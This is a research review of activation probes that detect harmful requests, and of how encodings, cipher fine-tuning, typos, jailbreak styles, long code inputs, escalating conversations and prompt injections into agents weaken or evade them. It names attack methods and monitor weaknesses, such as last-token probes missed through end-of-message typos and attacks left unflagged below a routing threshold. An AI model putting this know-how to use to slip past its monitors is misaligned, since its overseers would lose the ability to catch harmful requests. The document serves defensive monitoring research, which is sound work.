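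The corrected result also allows a rough comparison with refusals on the same prompts. A refusal can be treated as a score with two values, 1 for refused and 0 for answered. If $t$ is the harmful refusal rate and $f$ the harmless one, and ties count as half, then:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}$$

For encoded text, the refusal figures are about 0.50 for Llama, 0.64 for Mistral, 0.72 for Tülu and 0.78 for Qwen. Assuming the probe figures also come from look-alike characters, the probe's range of 0.618 to 0.811 is not much better. On Llama, even the lowest probe figure would be above the 0.50 for refusals, but prompt length alone could explain a difference of that size. These results therefore give little evidence that the models had knowledge about harm that they failed to use. The researchers think the lower scores suggest a weakened representation, but they don't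 claim this because 100 prompts of each kind are too few to settle it.

### What happens when a model learns the encoding

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* tests the decoding condition more directly, by comparing the same probe on a model before and after the model was taught to read an encoding. The probe detects requests for help with biological weapons and was trained on unencoded text. It averages token scores over 16-token windows, then averages the eight highest-scoring windows. This makes a single alarming word less likely to trigger the probe, although the windows overlap, so one extreme token can still raise all eight. Training adds a penalty for uneven scores within harmless conversations.

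The team tested five encodings that rearranged characters or replaced them with other letters or numbers. For each one, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on encoded everyday conversations and examples of how the encoding works. They did not retrain the probe.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.999 |
| Encoded, original model | 0.61–0.64 |
| Encoded, model fine-tuned to read it | 0.97–0.99 |

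Three other probe designs gave similar results. This is good evidence that the probe failed on the original model because the model could not read the text. Once the model could read it, much the same activation pattern distinguished harmful requests as in plain text. The team infers from the low probe scores that the original model could not read the encodings, so separately testing whether it could decode them would strengthen the argument. The remaining signal of just over 0.6 may come from clues such as length, which survive many encodings.

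The result does not show that the probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. One of the study's two main biology test sets took its harmless examples from ordinary chatbot traffic, which is easy to tell apart from requests about weapons. All the probes did worse on harmless prompts that mentioned dangerous organisms, such as crossword clues or questions about a word's origin. The study reports no refusal rates for the encoding experiment, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned models answered the requests that the probe flagged.

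### A probe as a defence for fine-tuning services

If a company lets customers fine-tune its models, an attacker can submit training data that looks innocent but teaches a model a private code, then make harmful requests in that code. Text filters may not flag these requests, even though the model can interpret them.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a linear probe as a defence. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B on harmless tasks and on several ciphers, then trained a single probe on activations from many of these copies. The probe reads the last token's activations at layer 32. The table shows the share of harmful requests each monitor caught when the requests were encoded in ciphers left out of the probe's training.

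| Monitor | New substitution cipher, familiar type | New way of hiding text in verse | Unfamiliar type of cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model checking its own input | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Separate frontier model | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The two language-model monitors had instructions to reject encrypted messages, which is easier to do when the input looks like gibberish. The probe's advantage was on messages hidden in verse, which looks like ordinary text.

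These results support using the probe to detect this kind of attack, but they are weak evidence that it detects harm. Every encoded request in the benchmark is harmful, because the researchers chose not to define harmless use of a cipher-trained model. The probe could therefore succeed by recognising encoded text or signs of cipher training in the model. That might be acceptable to a provider willing to block all secret codes, but not to one whose customers have legitimate uses for unusual notation.

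The researchers also removed the probe's direction, fit another, and repeated this about 100 times with almost no loss of AUROC. They conclude that harm occupies many dimensions. But the same result could occur if the harmful and harmless inputs differed in many ways besides harm, and here they also differed in whether the text was encoded.

The fine-tuning study's probe did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers when trained only on plain text, but much better when its training data also included one family of ciphers. This seems to conflict with the biological-weapons probe, which worked on encoded text without any encoded training examples. Part of the difference may come from the metrics, since the fine-tuning study reports accuracy at a threshold rather than AUROC. The studies also differ in model size, in how much of the input the probe reads, and in what the fine-tuning taught. The model copies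 fine-tuned for the attack had learned to answer harmful requests as well as to read the cipher, which could have changed their activations further.

The researchers kept only ciphers that the model could use to produce harmful replies, so the benchmark largely satisfies the decoding condition. They decoded the replies and scored their usefulness to an attacker to confirm that the attacks worked. But the results do not pair the probe's decision on each request with whether the model refused it, so they don't measure the detection-refusal gap.

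### Ordinary typing errors

Misspelled text usually satisfies the decoding condition because models cope well with typing errors, but probes can be more sensitive to them. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how much a single typo changes the activations of three open models. At the misspelled token, the activation vector turned by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, while its length stayed about the same. The vectors at the end of two unrelated prompts differed by only about 35 degrees on Llama-3.1-8B. The typo's effect was below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later.

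A probe that reads only the last token of the message is vulnerable to errors near the end. The team trained a linear probe on Llama using 29 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. They then added an average of 3.3 small errors in spelling, capitalization and punctuation to each test message, mostly near the end. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold could not restore the recall, because the errors lowered the scores of harmful prompts more than they raised those of harmless ones.

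For the last-token probe, the location of the errors mattered more than their number. Misspelling every second word lowered its recall by 6.9 points, while a few errors near the end of the message lowered it by 12.0 points. Probes that pooled over the whole message lost more recall when the errors were spread throughout.

| Change in recall at 1% false positives | A few errors near the end | Every second word misspelled |
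|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| Small neural network, mean pooling | −0.3 points | −16.8 points |
| Attention pooling | −0.5 points | −3.8 points |
| Maximum-based pooling | −0.5 points | −3.9 points |

Two repairs take less work than replacing the probe. Training the last-token probe on misspelled examples reduced its loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. Adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message, and retraining the probe to read the end of that text, reduced the loss to 0.6. By the end of that text, most of the effect of a typo has faded. David and Fomin later used the same method for their classification instructions.

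Typing errors are still a smaller problem than unfamiliar data. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets, the last-token probe's recall at 1% false positives averaged only 38.9% on correctly typed prompts across the seven datasets with both classes. The added text raised this average to 47.2%.

The team measured the models' behaviour separately, on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Another language model compared each reply with the reply to the correctly typed version. Across three models and both levels of misspelling, the decision to refuse or answer changed in 27 of 294 harmful cases. Twelve changed towards refusal and 15 towards answering, and most of those 15 were on prompts with every second word misspelled. The probe's recall was measured on a different and much larger set of prompts, so it cannot be combined with these figures to calculate a detection-refusal gap. The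 results do suggest that a few typos can make a last-token probe miss many harmful requests while the model's refusals stay almost the same, whereas the usual hope is that a probe will keep working after refusal fails.

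## Testing on jailbreak styles the probe has not seen

Most jailbreaks keep the request readable but rephrase it or change the text around it. A successful jailbreak could make the model represent the request as harmless, or it could weaken the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. A harmfulness probe can help only in the second case. Which happens may depend on the jailbreak style, such as an optimised suffix, a role-play template or persuasion.

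A jailbreak suffix cannot change the activations on the request, because the request's tokens come before it. It can change only the activations on the suffix and later tokens, which are the ones most probes use. A rewrite of the request, or a template placed before it, can change the activations on the request itself.

In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, which leaves every activation on the prompt unchanged. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested this attack on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that the harm signal was good enough for monitoring but not for steering. A monitor that read the harm direction still caught every attacked harmful prompt and flagged no harmless ones. Adding the same direction to the model's activations during the reply raised refusals of harmful prompts to between 71% and 83% at the best settings, but the model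 then also refused 40% to 50% of harmless prompts.

### How far jailbreaks lower the harm reading

Ball and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether jailbreaks hide the harmfulness of a prompt. The 2026 version covers 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful prompts and seven chat models. Four of the models (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B) were easy to jailbreak, while most of the attacks failed on the three Llama models.

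The team had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with much the same words and structure. These rewrites are harder negatives than the usual Alpaca instructions. The team computed a harmfulness direction by averaging the difference in activations between the two versions at the end of the instruction. They measured perceived harmfulness as the cosine similarity between this direction and a prompt's activation, and compared it for requests with and without a jailbreak.

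Successful jailbreaks lowered the similarity in most of the models, with the largest drop in Vicuna-13B and a much smaller one in MPT-7B. But styles that caused larger drops did not consistently succeed more often. The two styles with the largest drops hide the request among unrelated writing tasks, and they succeeded on 79% and 33% of prompts on Vicuna-13B. On Qwen, a persona template succeeded on 96% of prompts with a comparatively small drop.

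The team also tested whether the drop contributes to success. For each style, they computed a jailbreak vector $v$, the mean activation with the jailbreak minus the mean without it. Subtracting one style's vector while the model processed attacks that had previously worked stopped nearly all of them, including attacks in other styles. They then removed the part of each vector that lies along the harmfulness direction $h$ and tried again with what was left:

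$$r = v - \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\, h$$

| Attacks that still succeeded after subtracting | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT-7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Without the harm component, the vectors lost much of their effect on Vicuna and Qwen but almost none on MPT. Suppressing the harmfulness direction, whatever it measures, seems to be a large part of how these jailbreaks work on three of the models.

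Ball and colleagues' direction may partly measure expected refusal. They validated it by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction would also do that. They say they read activations at the last instruction token, but an example in their 2024 preprint counts the markers before the reply as part of the instruction. The activations would then come from close to the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that they track expected refusal. Ball and colleagues recognised the problem and built a second direction from activations averaged over all the instruction's tokens. It led to similar conclusions, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT.

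The published version changed one of the main findings. In the 2024 preprint, Ball and colleagues tested only Vicuna-13B and reported that more potent jailbreaks tended to suppress the harm component more. After adding six models, they no longer found a clear relationship. The published version also introduced the second direction and the test that removes the harm component.

The preprint's exceptions show that a low harm reading is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak to work. Two styles that distort spelling pushed the reading below zero but succeeded less than 20% of the time, perhaps because the model could not always read the request. Two others, which demand an encyclopedia article or a fixed output format, sometimes succeeded while the reading stayed high.

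Neither version measured harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks, so the results do not show whether resetting a probe's threshold would make up for the drop.

### Probes that predict success instead of harm

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether probes work on attack methods left out of their training. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful prompts and ran the resulting prompts on five open models. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. An automated grader from HarmBench labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and the probes learned to predict that label from the last token of the prompt.

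These probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, not whether a request is harmful. Every request in the dataset is harmful, so the label does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model is about to refuse a bomb-making request, a perfect success probe would give that request a low score, while a perfect harmfulness probe would give it a high one. Poor results on new attack methods therefore do not show that a harmfulness probe would fail on those methods.

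Kirch and colleagues compared a linear probe with two nonlinear ones, a small neural network and a small transformer. On new jailbreak attempts that used methods from the training data, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For methods left out of training, average accuracy across the three designs was 41% to 64% on four of the models and 74% to 79% on Ministral-8B. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

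The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the held-out sets appear to include all 300 prompts for each method. If a method fails on 90% of them, a probe that always predicts failure scores 90% and one that always predicts success scores 10%. An accuracy below 50% may mean only that the probe predicts success too often or too rarely for the new method.

An earlier version of *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, by Kirch, Field and Casper, avoids this problem by using equal numbers of successes and failures for each held-out method. It covers only Gemma-7B. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 93% on familiar methods to 64% on new ones, and the neural network's fell from 87% to 59%.

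Even this drop may come from the probe having learned to recognise methods, which is a simpler explanation than different mechanisms. On Gemma, the best method succeeded 83% of the time and the median one 4%, and activations clustered by method, so a probe could predict success fairly well from the method alone. If the team balanced successes and failures over the whole dataset, as their sample sizes suggest, a classifier given only the method would have been right about 78% of the time. This wouldn't help with a held-out method, where the probe has to separate successful requests from failed ones within a single style. A fairer comparison would also measure accuracy within each method seen in training.

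The interventions are good evidence that the features the probes found influence compliance. Kirch and colleagues changed the activations in each model's middle layer until the probe predicted success or failure, while limiting the damage to general knowledge. Without any change, the models complied with an average of 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing towards success with the neural network probe raised this to 41.0%, and pushing towards failure lowered it to 4.8%. The linear probe had weaker effects, at 27.8% and 15.2%. However, a change that only weakened or strengthened refusal would give the same result.

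### Where the probe and the model's components disagree

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, comparing a probe's output with the parts of the model that produce a refusal. It covers seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts and applied them at the last token of jailbreak prompts. They then looked for the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) with the most influence on how the reply begins.

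A language model gives every possible next token a score. If $F(x)$ is a head's output on prompt $x$, its dot product with a token's column of the output matrix, $W_{\text{token}}$, is the head's direct contribution to that token's score. The team measured how far each head favours refusal:

$$\text{refusal score} = F(x)^\top W_{\text{Sorry}} - F(x)^\top W_{\text{Sure}}$$

In Llama-2-7B, one attention head stood out for promoting refusals and another for promoting agreement. The table shows their activity under five jailbreaks. Each head has its own scale, where 1 equals the refusal head's average on plain harmful prompts and the agreement head's average on plain harmless prompts.

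| Style of jailbreak | Refusal head | Agreement head | Probe in the final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested story (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 | Safe |
| Code task (CodeChameleon) | 0.48 | 1.00 | Safe |
| Mutated template (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 | Near the boundary |
| Evolved template (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 | Harmful |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 | Harmful |

He and colleagues describe a general pattern in which jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components. The nested story jailbreak fits this pattern well. PAIR does not, because it activated the agreement head but left the refusal head as active as on a plain harmful prompt. An optimised suffix had almost the same effect as PAIR on both heads. The two template methods suppressed the refusal head but barely activated the agreement head.

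Across prompts, the probe's output correlated with the shift in the heads at 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the model. Part of this agreement follows from the method, because the team chose words such as "Sorry" and "Sure" by finding the tokens that best matched the probe's direction, then chose the heads by their effect on those words.

Some successful attacks stayed close to the harmful prompts in activation space, so a probe could flag them even though the model answered. In other cases, the model began by refusing but then gave the harmful answer. For the same shift in the heads, the probe scored these prompts as more harmful than those the model answered directly. Phrase matching would count such replies as refusals and leave them out of the detection-refusal gap.

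He et al. treat the probe as a measure of perceived harm, but two of their three probe designs have directions that match words like "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other, as a probe for expected refusal would. If the probe does track expected refusal, that could also explain why it classifies PAIR prompts as harmful when Chua et al. found that their harm reading fell under PAIR, since their refusal reading stayed active.

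### Why the studies seem to conflict

Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks lower the harm score, while Zhao and colleagues found cases where suffixes and templates lowered the refusal score but left the harm score high. Both results can be true of the same prompt, because Ball and colleagues measured the drop from the unmodified request, whereas Zhao and colleagues checked which side of a boundary the score fell on. Suppose plain harmful requests average 0.55, harmless ones average 0.05 and the boundary is 0.30. A jailbreak could then lower a harmful request's score from 0.55 to 0.40, and a probe would still flag the request.

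The result can also depend on which token the probe reads. At the last template token, a lower harmfulness score may mostly reflect the model's failure to refuse. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that adversarial prompts markedly reduced similarity to the refusal direction at the last token, so similarity to any harmfulness direction that partly overlaps with the refusal direction would drop there too. Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at the last instruction token, where expected refusal has less influence.

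The labels also differ. Ball and colleagues contrasted harmful questions with closely matched harmless ones, Zhao and colleagues contrasted refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, and Kirch and colleagues used attack success. Only attack success varies among harmful requests, so it is not surprising that Kirch and colleagues found more differences between methods than a study of harm would.

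Results also vary by model. The harm reading fell a lot in Vicuna-13B but only a little in MPT-7B, even though several jailbreak styles succeeded against MPT-7B on more than 60% of prompts. No study has yet run all these measures on the same prompts and models.

The evidence so far suggests that a probe's ability to detect harm depends on the jailbreak style. Optimised suffixes and some persona templates often weaken refusal but leave a usable harm signal. Persuasion and rewriting by another model can lower the harm reading as well as weaken refusal, although the rewritten request may really be less harmful. Nested stories and code tasks gave the least sign of harm, since the *JailbreakScope* probe classified them as safe at every layer of Llama-2-7B. A probe trained only on plain requests is most likely to miss these.

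### Holding out a whole style

Testing a probe on an unseen style requires removing every example of that style from the data used to train the probe and to choose its layer, pooling rule and threshold. For example, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a study of attempts to extract hidden instructions, excludes one family of attacks from training and validation, tests on that family alone, and uses separate harmless prompts for each stage.

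Prompts that use the same method of attack should count as one style, even if they have different names. In the preprint by Ball and colleagues, activations for several persona templates clustered together, so a probe trained on some of them has effectively seen the others. New prompts from the collection used for training do not count as a new style either. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested its detector on 200 prompts, half of them jailbreaks from the collection that reportedly supplied its training jailbreaks.

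As with encoded prompts, the underlying requests must also be new, and each style needs many different requests. *Beyond AUROC* found that the released prompts for one suffix attack all contained the same request and differed mainly in their suffixes. It rebuilt the set with 850 distinct requests and also tested them without the suffix, which separates the effect of the attack from the difficulty of the request.

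As with encodings, the builder also applies the same jailbreak to harmless requests. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows how much this control can matter. Its standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the usual test, but 0.87 when each attack was compared with a clean version of the same conversation. Training on matched negatives raised the lower figure to 0.98 for familiar applications.

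Before counting a miss, the builder needs to check that both the original request and the rewritten one break the policy. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models answered some of JailbreakBench's harmful requests without any attack, possibly because current policies no longer forbid them. An attacking model may also soften a request so much that it becomes harmless. Two people should therefore label each rewritten request without seeing the probe's score or the original label.

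This check can change the result considerably. Suppose a probe flags 30 of 100 rewritten requests, and the reviewers decide that 25 of the 70 it missed are no longer harmful. Its recall rises from 30% to 40% (30 out of 75). Those 25 requests also no longer count as failed refusals, because the model was right to answer them.

The replies also need to be graded carefully. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that graders use different definitions of success, so they may disagree about the same reply. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model understands the harmful intent and answers completely. By that standard, HarmBench's evaluation method had a precision of 52.7%, meaning that nearly half the successes it reported did not qualify. Kirch and colleagues found that their HarmBench grader agreed well with people on their own data, but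 that may not hold for other styles, so the builder should check a sample from each style by hand.

For each held-out style, the builder reports the probe's results and the model's refusal rates on the same harmful and harmless prompts. With 100 confirmed harmful requests, a recall near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to rank two styles with similar results.

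## Testing on long inputs, conversations and agents

Most tests so far have used a single short request. In a deployed product, a harmful request may be inside a million tokens of code, or a user may spread it over several messages that each look acceptable. If the model is an agent, meaning it can run commands, search the web or send messages, the harm may come from what it does rather than from any text it writes.

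### The Gemini cyberattack probes

Kramár and colleagues ran the most detailed test on long inputs. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from halfway through the model's layers. These requests are hard to detect because a request to exploit a software vulnerability can look much like a request to fix one.

The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short and only 41 multi-turn. They set the threshold on separate validation data and tested on nine kinds of input, four of which never appeared in training in any form. The table shows where each kind appeared and how much its error rate counts.

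| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | No | Yes | 50 |
| Harmless short security questions | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes | 5 |
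| Short attacks with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Short attacks rewritten by automated red teaming | No | No | Yes | 5 |

With $e_i$ for the error rate on each kind of input and $w_i$ for its weight, the overall error is:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses. The team chose these weights because real attacks are rare, so most alarms would otherwise be false. False alarms on harmless security questions carry little weight by comparison.

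The validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The weight for harmless security questions therefore had no effect on the threshold, and the threshold was not adjusted for length. The ordinary prompts also changed from non-coding requests in validation to coding requests in the test.

### A short attack in a million tokens

The team made long attacks by adding a short harmful request to a large amount of code from public repositories. The request came before all the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The ordinary long inputs contained a harmless coding request and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

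The selected probe in the table is the design the team used for further experiments. It takes the attention-weighted average of token scores in each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each input.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged | Red-team attacks missed |
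|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% | 47.56% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% | 43.39% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% | 35.50% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% | 42.46% |
| Maximum pooling, 20 scores | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% | 38.52% |
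| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% | 20.65% |

The attention probe missed only 9.98% of short attacks but 87.88% of long ones, so the added code caused the failure. Training the probe on long inputs solved the problem but multiplied the training cost by 22. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to build a system to move data in and out continually.

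The selected probe did almost as well when trained only on short inputs as when trained on long ones. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 230 long attacks, of which the probe trained on short inputs would have missed seven and the probe trained on long inputs three. A builder who cannot train on long inputs loses little by choosing a better pooling rule instead.

A probe can miss few long attacks just by flagging nearly everything. The probe that sums 20 separate maxima missed no long attacks, but it falsely flagged 82.14% of ordinary long inputs, compared with 1.12% of ordinary short ones. A version with fewer maxima falsely flagged 7.76% of the ordinary long inputs.

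The harmless inputs in the long test all contained ordinary coding requests, which are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. A builder should also test legitimate security questions placed at the same points in the same code, because the selected probe flagged 6.71% of such questions when they were short, almost ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts.

### Escalating conversations and rewritten attacks

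The selected probe missed 26.25% of the multi-turn attacks. These are synthetic conversations that start with harmless or ambiguous security questions and end with openly malicious ones. They are far shorter than the million-token inputs, so the misses are more likely due to the shortage of multi-turn training data than to dilution.

The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of these attacks but raised many false alarms on harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more balanced, though it still flagged a fifth of those conversations. Judging by the percentages, there were only 61 harmless conversations, so the selected probe's true false-alarm rate, measured at 11.48%, could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%.

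For the red-team test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a story containing the same request. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these stories. Rewriting can make a request harmless, so the team counted an attack as successful only if it got past the monitor and produced a harmful reply. A language model judged whether the reply was harmful by comparing it with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

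The team also let the attacking model see its failures and try again, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt without that feedback. An automated search for better attack instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. At 26%, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 78% of the time if every request were equally vulnerable. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but an attacker can still gain a lot just by retrying.

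### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

The team then combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Flash decides the cases in between. With thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ and probe score $s$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{Flash's verdict} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

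To find the thresholds, the team starts with a system that sends every input to Flash. It then moves inputs to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step choosing the end that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. Sometimes this lowers the error, because the probe is right on some inputs that Flash gets wrong.

The combined system had lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every input. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy. An attack that scores below $\tau_1$ is never sent to Flash, so Flash cannot correct the probe's most confident mistakes.

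The overall errors reported for single detectors are 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash, but these figures match a weight of 2 for misses, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the same error rates give about 4.2% and 3.1%. Flash still has the lower error, and its lead is wider because the probe's misses count for more.

Kramár and colleagues do not compare the probes with Gemini's own refusals. Gemini may have refused many of the attacks that the selected probe missed, as well as many that it caught. The study therefore shows how well a probe classifies long inputs and conversations, but not the size of the detection-refusal gap on them.

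### Measuring drift across turns

A harmful task can also consist of steps that are each acceptable. An agent might look up a database password for a legitimate reason, copy some records, and then send a file. A probe that scores each message separately may classify them all as harmless.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured how the activations change as such a conversation develops. (They are a different team from both groups led by a Wang in earlier sections.) Their system, DART, reads the last token's activation at one layer after each new segment, such as a user message or a tool result. With $h_0$ for the activation after the system prompt alone, $h_{i+1}$ for the activation after segment $i$, and $u$ for a direction learned from examples, the score for each segment and the running total are:

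$$r_i = (h_{i+1} - h_i)^\top u, \qquad A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t} r_i = (h_{t+1} - h_0)^\top u$$

DART raises an alarm when $A_t$ crosses a threshold. The intermediate activations cancel in the sum, so $A_t$ depends only on the starting point and the latest activation. If all conversations share a system prompt, $A_t$ therefore ranks them exactly as an ordinary linear probe along $u$ would. DART differs from an ordinary probe in how it finds $u$, and it also shows which segment contributed most to $A_t$.

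The direction starts as the mean change in harmful conversations minus the mean change in harmless ones. Over several turns, ordinary segments can therefore offset a harmful one. If each ordinary segment lowers the total by 6 and an injected harmful instruction raises it by 10, three ordinary segments and the injection bring the total to −8. This is lower than at the start, so the attack goes unnoticed. In one diagnostic run on Qwen3-8B, ordinary segments averaged about −6, and the total peaked on the opening segment in every harmful conversation.

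To correct this, the researchers removed the direction's component along the average harmless change, then its components along the main directions in which harmless changes vary. The removed components mostly reflected how far the conversation had progressed, whether a segment came from a user or a tool, and which tool.

They tested the result on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 harmful and 40 harmless conversations from each of two benchmarks, MT-AgentRisk and ASEval. MT-AgentRisk splits a harmful task into user messages that are each permissible on their own, and pairs it with a harmless conversation that uses the same tools. ASEval plants harmful instructions in an otherwise harmless task.

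| | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that ended without a refusal, no defence | 84% | 97% |
| Attacks flagged | 100% | 60–85% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 0–28%, average 12% | 0% |
| Attacks that ended without a refusal, with DART | 25% | 52% |

On MT-AgentRisk, DART flagged every attack at this threshold, including the 84% that the undefended models did not refuse, so the detection-refusal gap is 84% of attacks. On ASEval, the gap is at least 72% of attacks on average. These gaps are among the largest in the studies covered here. However, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent's final response was not a refusal, even if the agent did not complete the harmful task.

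Correcting the direction mattered most on ASEval, where the uncorrected direction caught only 7% to 40% of attacks. With the correction, the segment that contributed most to the total was an injected one 78% to 83% of the time on five of the six models. Picking a segment at random would have found an injected one 22% to 30% of the time.

### What the drift score detects

One result casts doubt on the idea that DART detects harm as it builds up. When DART raises an alarm, it gives the agent a reminder that quotes the segment that contributed most to its score. On four models, the researchers tried quoting the top two segments instead. This made no difference in 158 of 160 attacks, apparently because the alarm came on the first turn, when there was only one segment to quote. If so, the opening message already looked different from its harmless counterpart, and the score did not need to accumulate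 over several turns. Running a word-count classifier on the opening messages would show whether wording explains the difference.

ActorBreaker, a conversational test, has better controls. Its attacks approach a harmful goal through questions about a related person or organisation, and its harmless conversations cover the same subject. Using the uncorrected direction, the monitor caught 92% to 100% of successful attacks on five models and flagged 7% to 15% of harmless conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught only 14% of successful attacks, although it caught every MT-AgentRisk attack on the same model. Good results on one kind of multi-turn attack therefore may not carry over to another.

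The score mostly detects the presence of a planted instruction, harmful or not. On Qwen3-8B, a direction learned from such attacks flagged 100% of malicious instructions and 98% of harmless ones in the same format. It flagged no long passages of ordinary text, so length was not the cause. When the researchers kept the format fixed and varied only the goal, they could still separate harmful goals from harmless ones, so some information about harm was present, but it didn't much affect which inputs triggered an alarm.

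The method also does poorly when the agent makes an unsafe choice, such as sharing a confidential file, without a planted instruction. On a benchmark of such cases, its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models and close to 0.5 for the weakest. Wang and colleagues suggest that a planted instruction changes the activations sharply because it brings in foreign text, while an unsafe tool call looks much like an ordinary one.

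Detecting an attack does not guarantee stopping it. DART's reminder quotes the suspicious text with an instruction not to follow it. On one set of data-stealing attacks against Qwen3-8B, this reminder raised the attacks' success rate from 33% to 87%, apparently because the model treated the quotation as a new instruction. Replacing the suspicious text with a note that it had been withheld reduced the rate to zero. The response to an alarm therefore needs to be tested separately from the probe.

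### Two probes inside a research agent

DART's alarms show a gap, but they don't show where in a task the refusal fails. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, looked for that point in agents that plan an investigation, search the web and write a report. They used WebThinker, an open agent that runs on the model QwQ-32B. Phrase matching counted 7% of 313 harmful requests as answered when the team gave them directly to the model, and 49% when it gave them to the agent. A language model judge put the figures at 0% and 42%.

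The team trained two linear probes on last-layer activations. Both have the same form as the probes in earlier sections, but their labels differ.

| | Refusal probe | Harmfulness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | 2,728 refusals | 3,780 harmful questions with helpful answers |
| Negative examples | 2,506 other replies | 5,017 refused harmful questions and harmless conversations |
| Test accuracy | 89.19% | 91.12% |

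They used the refusal probe to study the roles that the agent assigns to its model, such as planner or writing assistant. Harmful questions alone got past the model 9.9% of the time. Adding a role description raised this to between 13% and 22%, and giving the model a concrete task within the role raised it to between 51% and 76%. To compare activations across these conditions, the team measured how far each lay from the probe's boundary:

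$$d = \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

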